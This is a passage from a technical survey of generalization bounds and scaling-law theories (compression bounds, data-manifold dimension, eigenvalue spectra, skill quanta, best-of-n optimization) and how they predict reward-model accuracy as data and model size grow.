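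The same paper includes the published calculation closest to a bound for a reward model. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used SubLoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 on QQP and on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. Starting from pretrained weights gave error bounds below 50% (35.3% on QQP and 38.9% on CoLA), while starting from random weights gave bounds above 50% (71.7% and 53.4%).

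Even the better bounds are modest. About 63% of QQP pairs have different meanings, so always answering "different" gives an error of about 37%. About 70% of CoLA sentences are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" does better than the bound guarantees. In preference data, always choosing the first response gives an error of about 50% if the order of the two responses is random. But a set of 64,000 comparisons is less than a fifth the size of QQP, so a description of the same length would have a penalty 2.4 times as large. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed these bounds at one model size, so their results don't show how the bounds change as a model grows.

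In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for much larger models by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so they used a result that only requires each token to be random given the ones before it. Their bound therefore applies to new continuations of text in the training set, not to entirely new text. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use Llama 2 models whose weights had simply been rounded to two bits.

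On this fixed amount of data, the bound on loss rose from 4.28 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model to 4.51 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter one. All three are non-vacuous, since guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits. GPT-2 models showed the same pattern. Larger models had lower training loss, but their longer descriptions raised the bound by more than the lower loss reduced it. The bound is therefore lowest for the smallest model, even though larger models do better.

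Counting tokens wouldn't help with reward models. A comparison between two long responses may contain thousands of tokens, but it has only one label.

### Increasing data and model size together

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtained bounds that do improve with size. They assumed that developers use about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of a fixed computing budget for pretraining. Their bound on the loss of a rounded, slightly smoothed model is

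training loss + 𝒞·ln V + Σ·√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + rounding loss.

V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and 𝒞 is the complexity, the description length per token of training data. With b bits per parameter, 𝒞 is approximately b·ln 2 times the ratio of parameters to tokens. Smoothing mixes the model's predictions with a little random guessing, so no single token can have a very large loss. The table uses the paper's worked example, with 50,000 possible tokens and three bits per parameter.

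| Term | Value in nats per token | If model and data grow together |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒞·ln V | 1.2 | Stays the same |
| √(2𝒞), from smoothing | 0.47 | Stays the same |
| Rounding loss | 0.1 | Falls |
| Σ·√𝒞, from variation in the loss | 0.03 | Falls |

The total is about 1.8 nats. Added to a training loss of about 2, it gives a bound well below the 11 nats that guessing would give. Only a small part of the total shrinks with scale. Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with four bits per parameter. Their fit implies that Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion, which lowers its term from about 0.28 to 0.12 nats. The bound also improves because training loss falls.

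The result depends on the data growing with the model. If the dataset stays the same, doubling the parameters doubles 𝒞 and therefore the largest term. The 13-billion-parameter reward model has about 200,000 parameters per comparison, four million times the ratio that Finzi and colleagues assume. Matching their ratio would take 260 billion comparisons.

A second version of the bound is easier to apply to reward models because it doesn't count parameters. Instead, it estimates how much information training has moved from the data into the weights. The estimate is the sum, over all training examples, of the model's loss just before it trains on the example minus the final model's loss on the same example. For the Pythia models, this sum grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count, while the data grew in proportion to the parameter count, so the complexity per token fell. Below about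 20 to 30 billion parameters, counting parameters still gives a smaller bound.

Suppose a reward model's log loss falls by 0.01 nats each time the data doubles (an invented figure). Over 64,000 comparisons, the loss above its final value adds up to about 920 nats, however many parameters the model has. The compression formula turns this into a penalty of 8.5 percentage points. The penalty is only an estimate, because one step in the derivation isn't a strict inequality.

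For a log-linear curve like this one, the sum grows in proportion to n, so the penalty is 8.5 points at every dataset size. If log loss behaves as accuracy does in the formula by Bai and colleagues, the penalty is also the same for every model size, and the bound is better for larger models only because their training loss is lower.

### Bounds for reward models

The table compares these bounds for a model trained on about 64,000 comparisons.

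| Bound | Does it fall as the model grows? | Is it non-vacuous? | Does it apply to fine-tuning on comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | No | No | Yes |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Usually, because larger models need fewer directions | Possibly, depending on the constant | Only if training stays in the random subspace |
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues | Slightly and unevenly for loss, not for classification error | Yes for pretraining and two fine-tuning tasks | Yes, for a compressed model |
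| Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues | No, if the data stay the same | Yes for pretraining, up to 70 billion parameters | No, it needs a label for every token |
| Finzi and colleagues, counting parameters | Yes, if the data grow with the model | Yes for pretraining | Not usefully, with so few comparisons |

Several papers prove bounds specifically for reward models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a uniform-convergence bound on the log loss. *LEASE* (2024) uses Rademacher complexity to prove a bound for reward models trained partly on labels that another model generated. Both use the kind of argument that gives vacuous bounds for large networks, as the random-label experiments show, unless something else restricts the model class.

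The PAC-Bayes bound in *VRM* is closer to the compression approach. *VRM* argues that an ordinary reward model has a looser bound than the paper's own design, because the KL term in an ordinary model is fixed and training can't reduce it. But this argument only compares formulas, and we would need a numerical value to know whether either bound beats guessing.

Such calculations are possible for large models in a different kind of post-training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers billion-parameter language models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's in four domains, and 6–11% below the measured accuracy. The researchers got these results by training a compact version of each model that stayed within the number of parameters the bound allowed.

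Researchers could compute a similar bound for reward models with existing methods. If a reward model needed 774 directions, as RoBERTa-Large did on QQP, and stored each number in four bits, the compression penalty at 64,000 comparisons would be 13 points. A training accuracy of 68% would then guarantee a true accuracy of at least 55%. A held-out set of 5,000 comparisons gives a much tighter guarantee, to within about two points. The bound would instead be useful for comparing model sizes, since computing it at several sizes would show whether the penalty falls as accuracy rises, and by how much.

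## Which theories produce slow or logarithmic gains?

Some theories calculate the typical error on one kind of data, unlike the bounds in the last three sections, and many of these theories give exponents well below 1/2. In all of them, there is always more to learn, but what remains gets steadily smaller, rarer or harder. Researchers have tested only one of these theories on preference data, and that test measured the reward of selected responses rather than pairwise accuracy.

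### When slow learning is possible

When a model has a fixed number of parameters, its error eventually falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 1/2 or 1 depending on how we measure error. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) therefore conjectures that smaller exponents, which mean slower learning, require data of unbounded complexity that no finite set of parameters can fully describe.

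Bousquet and colleagues proved that, for a fixed distribution with noiseless labels, every class of functions falls into one of three groups. As the number of training examples n grows, the error shrinks exponentially, as 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) defines "arbitrarily slowly" to mean that, for any rate that goes to zero, however slow, no learning method can beat that rate on every distribution.

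A network of fixed size can't improve arbitrarily slowly forever, but its eventual rate may appear only at much larger sample sizes, as with Hanneke and Xu's rates for noisy labels. A class with no size limit may therefore better describe a reward model trained on 64,000 comparisons. The theorem allows slow learning curves but doesn't identify the data that would produce them.

### The dimension of the data

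Points on a sheet of paper have three coordinates in a room, but there are only two independent ways to move along the sheet. In the same way, prompts and responses may vary in far fewer ways than their embeddings have coordinates. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that this smaller number, d, determines the exponent. (It describes the data, whereas the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning counts directions in which the weights change.)

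Suppose a model with N parameters divides a d-dimensional region into about N boxes with sides of length s, so that N = s^(−d). If it fits a linear function to a smooth target in each box, its error is of order s² and its squared error of order s⁴. Therefore

excess loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

The same rule holds for log loss. Targets with a simple structure can be easier to learn than the formula implies. For example, if the target is a sum of parts that depend on different coordinates, the exponent depends only on the part with the most coordinates.

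*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to data. The distance from a new input to the nearest of n training inputs shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the model matches a smooth target at every training input, its loss at the new input typically grows with the fourth power of that distance, so the exponent is again 4/d. This applies when the model has many more parameters than examples, as reward models do. When there are far more examples than parameters, the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks as 1/n on any dataset.

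Preference labels are noisy, so a reward model shouldn't fit them exactly. With noise, the Hölder-class rate for a function this smooth has exponent 4/(d+4), which is close to 4/d when d is large.

This theory has an advantage over the Hölder bounds, because Sharma and Kaplan also measure d without using the learning curve. They treat a network's final-layer activations as points and compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points if d is 1, but for only about one in 1,000 if d is 10.

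The results are mixed. When small networks learned to copy random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, dividing 4 by the measured exponent gave almost exactly the measured dimension. For GPT-type language models, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. Bahri and colleagues found a good match for the data exponent in similar synthetic experiments and a less clear match for image classifiers.

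Neither paper tests preference data. We can apply the theory to accuracy through the earlier result that excess error is at most proportional to the typical error in reward gaps, which has an exponent of 2/d. The exponent of 0.14 estimated for the Reddit study would then correspond to a dimension of about 14. If reward gaps are spread evenly around zero, the exponent is nearer 4/d and the dimension is about 29. With d = 14, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons brings the nearest training example only 14% closer, so the curve would look almost straight.

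Both values of d are well below the 90 or more measured for language models. These results may be consistent, because Sharma and Kaplan define the dimension by what the task requires, and ranking two responses may require less than predicting every next word. Measuring d in the final layer of a trained reward model would help settle this.

### Directions of unequal size

Linear models can also learn slowly if they have infinitely many features of very unequal importance. The variance of the data along each independent direction is called an eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. A model learns the directions with large eigenvalues first because they affect every example strongly.

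Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculate the average learning curve for kernel regression, a linear method of this kind. By their formula, the error remaining in direction k after n examples is

E_k(n) = E_k(0)·c(n) / (1 + n·λ_k/κ(n))²,

where λ_k is the eigenvalue, and c(n) and κ(n) are the same for all directions. The model has mostly learned a direction once n·λ_k is well above κ(n). The formula also describes extremely wide neural networks, which behave like kernel methods during training, and it fitted experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

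When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, where D is large, a model learns the target in stages. Learning the linear part takes about D examples, the quadratic part about D² and the cubic part about D³, so the stages are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If each part contributed equally to the error, the total error would fall by the same amount each time the data grew D-fold, but the theory doesn't require equal contributions.

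*Coupled Scaling* (2026) explains that two models can learn the same target at different rates because the target may lie mostly along one model's large directions and the other's small ones. Pretraining could therefore speed up reward learning by enlarging the directions that matter to people.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, add model size to this picture. They assume that the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a) for some a above 1, and that a model with M parameters sees only M random mixtures of the features. Training makes a single pass through N examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error above the noise level is

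M^(−(a−1)) + N^(−(a−1)/a).

Both terms fall, so larger models do better. In simulations with a = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.33.

A standard analysis would include a variance term that grows with M. Here the variance is roughly the number of directions the model has fitted, divided by N. A single pass mostly fits directions with eigenvalues above about 1/N, and there are only N^(1/a) of these. With a = 1.5 and 64,000 examples, the variance therefore stops growing at about 1,600 parameters. Past that point, increasing N shrinks the variance at the same rate as the second term in the formula.

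Lin and colleagues conjecture that scaling laws for language models look simple for the same reason, since developers train these models for one or a few passes over the data. Developers also train many reward models for a single pass. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extends the analysis to several passes, where error still falls as a power of model size and of the number of training steps.

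One version of the theorem gives a logarithmic rate. If the eigenvalues are proportional to 1/(i·logᵃ(i+1)), a spectrum with a much heavier tail, the squared error is of order

1/log^(a−1)(M) + 1/log^(a−1)(N).

With a = 3, the typical error in a prediction falls as 1/log N when the model is large enough. An excess error that fell at this rate would shrink by 19% between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. It would have to start at 17.6 points to produce the 3.3-point gain in the Reddit study, and the three doublings would add 1.26, 1.09 and 0.95 points. The gain is close to log-linear over this range, but accuracy never passes the noise ceiling. But the theorem assumes normally distributed features and numerical labels, and no one appears to have measured whether reward models have such a spectrum.

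### Skills of unequal frequency

Slow learning may also come from rare cases. In Hutter's model, each example has one feature that determines its label, such as a word to classify. The learner memorises every feature it has seen, so its error is the probability that the next feature is new:

error = Σ_k f_k·(1 − f_k)ⁿ,

where f_k is the frequency of feature k. Suppose f_k is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a version of Zipf's law for word frequencies. After n examples, the learner has probably seen most features with frequencies above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+α)). The combined frequency of the rest, and therefore the error, is of order n^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent is 1/2 when α = 1 and 1/11 when α = 0.1.

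In Hutter's model, noisy labels add a separate term of order n^(−1/2) or 1/n, depending on the loss, and leave the slow term unchanged. If comparisons resemble this model, rare situations rather than annotator disagreement would limit accuracy on large datasets. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, and it leaves out model size.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the features with skills, called quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the loss from missing skills falls as N^(−α). If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples that use it, the loss falls with data as n^(−α/(1+α)), as in Hutter's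 model.

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the answer depended on whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. With α = 0.4, the average loss fell roughly along the predicted power laws as networks and datasets grew. But networks failed at each individual subtask until they reached a certain size or amount of data, and then solved it.

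The evidence from language models is weaker. For six Pythia models, the loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but a seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit. Loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting a token usually takes more than one skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps.

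We can also check the relation between the two exponents against two published fits for large language models, quoted by Lin and colleagues. In the first, the size exponent is 0.34, from which the skills theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. In the second, the size exponent is 0.35 and the predicted data exponent is 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37.

The two theories are hard to tell apart by their exponents, because setting a = 1 + α turns the eigenvalue formula into the skills formula. The table shows what each theory would need in order to match the exponent of 0.14 for excess error. For the linear model, this assumes that excess error is proportional to the square root of the squared error.

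| Theory | Value needed | Resulting exponent for model size | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data dimension (Sharma and Kaplan; Bahri and colleagues) | d ≈ 14 | 0.14 | Synthetic data, images, language modelling |
| Power-law spectrum (Lin and colleagues) | a ≈ 1.39 | 0.19 | Simulated linear regression |
| Unseen features (Hutter) | α ≈ 0.16 | None | Simulated data, words in a book |
| Skills (Michaud and colleagues) | α ≈ 0.16 | 0.16 | An artificial task, language modelling |

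As with the Hölder rate, a real test requires measuring each theory's adjustable quantity independently of the learning curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this for language modelling in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They say that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for a modern language model trained on natural text.

Their formula uses two statistics of the text: how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. It has no free parameters, and its predictions closely match the data exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on two datasets. Preference comparisons have no obvious equivalent of these statistics, because each has only one label.

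In the skills theory, data and model size both limit the number of skills a model can learn. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on how much unique data is available, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Larger reward models should then gain at least as much from extra comparisons as smaller ones. WorldPM's results on objective tests fit this prediction, but the learning curves that Shen and colleagues measured on single datasets do not.

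### A derivation of log-linear gains

With one change, the skills model gives an exactly log-linear gain. The following derivation is an illustration, not a tested theory of reward models.

Suppose a reward model guesses on each test pair until the number of comparisons passes that pair's threshold, and from then on always ranks the more popular response higher. Let c be the noise ceiling, the same for every pair, and F(n) the share of pairs whose threshold is at or below n. Then

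accuracy(n) = 1/2 + (c − 1/2)·F(n).

If the thresholds are spread evenly in log n between n₀ and n₁,

F(n) = ln(n/n₀) / ln(n₁/n₀),

and each doubling of the data adds (c − 1/2)·ln 2 / ln(n₁/n₀) to accuracy. The gain is constant until n reaches n₁, when there are no thresholds left to pass.

For example, suppose the ceiling is 80% and a reward model has 70% accuracy at 8,000 comparisons. Deciding a pair raises the model's accuracy on it from 50% to 80%, so a third of the pairs are still undecided. If accuracy rises by 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, each doubling decides 3.7% of all pairs. The last pair then reaches its threshold at 4.4 million comparisons, the same number calculated earlier for a log-linear gain.

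The thresholds don't have to be sharp. If accuracy on each pair rises gradually, following the same curve in log n from different starting points, the average is still a straight line except near the two ends. But a different spread of thresholds gives a different learning curve.

| Thresholds | Accuracy as data grow |
|---|---|
| All about the same | Flat, then a sudden rise |
| Spread evenly in log n | Log-linear until the last threshold |
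| Share above n falls as n^(−a) | Power law with exponent a |
| Share above n falls as 1/log n | Excess error falls as 1/log n |

Skills with frequencies proportional to 1/k, which is α = 0 in the skills theory, would produce an even spread. The skills between any frequency and half of it would then account for the same share of examples. Hutter found roughly this pattern in the words of a book. The pattern can't continue forever, because the shares would eventually add up to more than 100%, so the straight line must also end.

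Data with a layered structure could have a similar effect. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses data generated by a grammar with L layers, v symbols and m ways to expand each symbol. The learning curve is S-shaped and steepest at around v·m^L examples, so each extra layer multiplies the data required by m. A dataset that mixed judgements of different depths could have thresholds evenly spaced in log n.

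Pairs with nearly equal rewards don't by themselves produce a slow gain, because misordering them reduces accuracy so little. If reward gaps are spread evenly near zero and the errors in estimating them shrink as 1/√n, the excess error is of order 1/n.

WorldPM's logarithmic gain on pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer looks more like this theoretical model than any other measurement does. To test the theory directly, researchers could save a reward model at many points in training and record when it starts to rank each test pair correctly. If the theory is right, these thresholds should be evenly spread in log n, and most pairs should stay correct once the reward model has learned them.

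### Choosing the best response

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derives a logarithm in a different way. The true reward a developer can gain by choosing responses with a reward model trained on M comparisons is of order √min(log M, K), where K is the divergence budget, a limit on how far the choices may move from the original model's usual responses.

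The proof treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from choosing well can then be no larger than the expected maximum of the draws that the comparisons provide information about, measured from the mean. For m draws, each measured from the mean, and any t > 0,

e^(t·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t·max)] ≤ m·e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of all m exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

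E[max] ≤ (ln m)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t makes the right side σ√(2 ln m). Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the gain is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M), or less if only some of those responses suit the prompt. A similar calculation with K in place of ln m gives a limit of σ√(2K), and the smaller limit applies.

When K is large, sampling about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair and picking the best nearly reaches this bound. The maximum of √(2M) draws is about σ√(2 ln √(2M)), which is smaller than the bound by a factor of roughly √2. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once M is large.

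In the noiseless procedure, the ranking of the compared responses is perfect at every M, and the gain grows only because the ranking covers more responses, so this isn't a theory of pairwise accuracy. Taken literally, the theory also rules out any gain on responses outside the comparisons. The experiment tested reward models on new prompts, so its gains must come from generalisation, which the theory represents only through the fraction of compared responses that suit a given prompt.

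Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding 300 comparisons for each new prompt. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-n selection achieved at any n. They fitted a + b·f(M) with four choices of f. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

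The first two are practically indistinguishable. Even over this 500-fold range of data, √log M rises by only 40% and is nearly a straight line in log M. A paired test found no significant difference between them for the smallest model. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. (About a third of the noisy labels, 33.6%, differed from the noiseless ones, so the noise ceiling on those pairs was about 66%.)

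The fits also left out curves that level off, such as a − b·M^(−1/2), the form standard bounds suggest. Both √M and M grow faster than any of the theories here predict. As a rough check, the next table compares the published R² values with those we would get from ten points lying exactly on a given curve, spaced evenly in √log M as in the experiment. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model come from a method that reweights responses by their scores, though best-of-n gave almost the same fit for √log M.

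| Function fitted | Measured, 0.6 billion | Exact √log M curve | Measured, 4 billion | Exact a − b·M^(−1/5) curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 1.00 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.971 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.82 | 0.721 | 0.72 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.60 | 0.476 | 0.49 |

The smallest reward model behaves much as the theory predicts. The largest looks more like a power law that levels off, with an exponent of about 1/5. An exponent of 1/2 fits neither, because a √log M fit would then have an R² of only 0.89 even without measurement error, and the lowest published value in any setting is 0.947. So these experiments are evidence against the standard exponent for optimised reward, but they don't show that the gains continue logarithmically.
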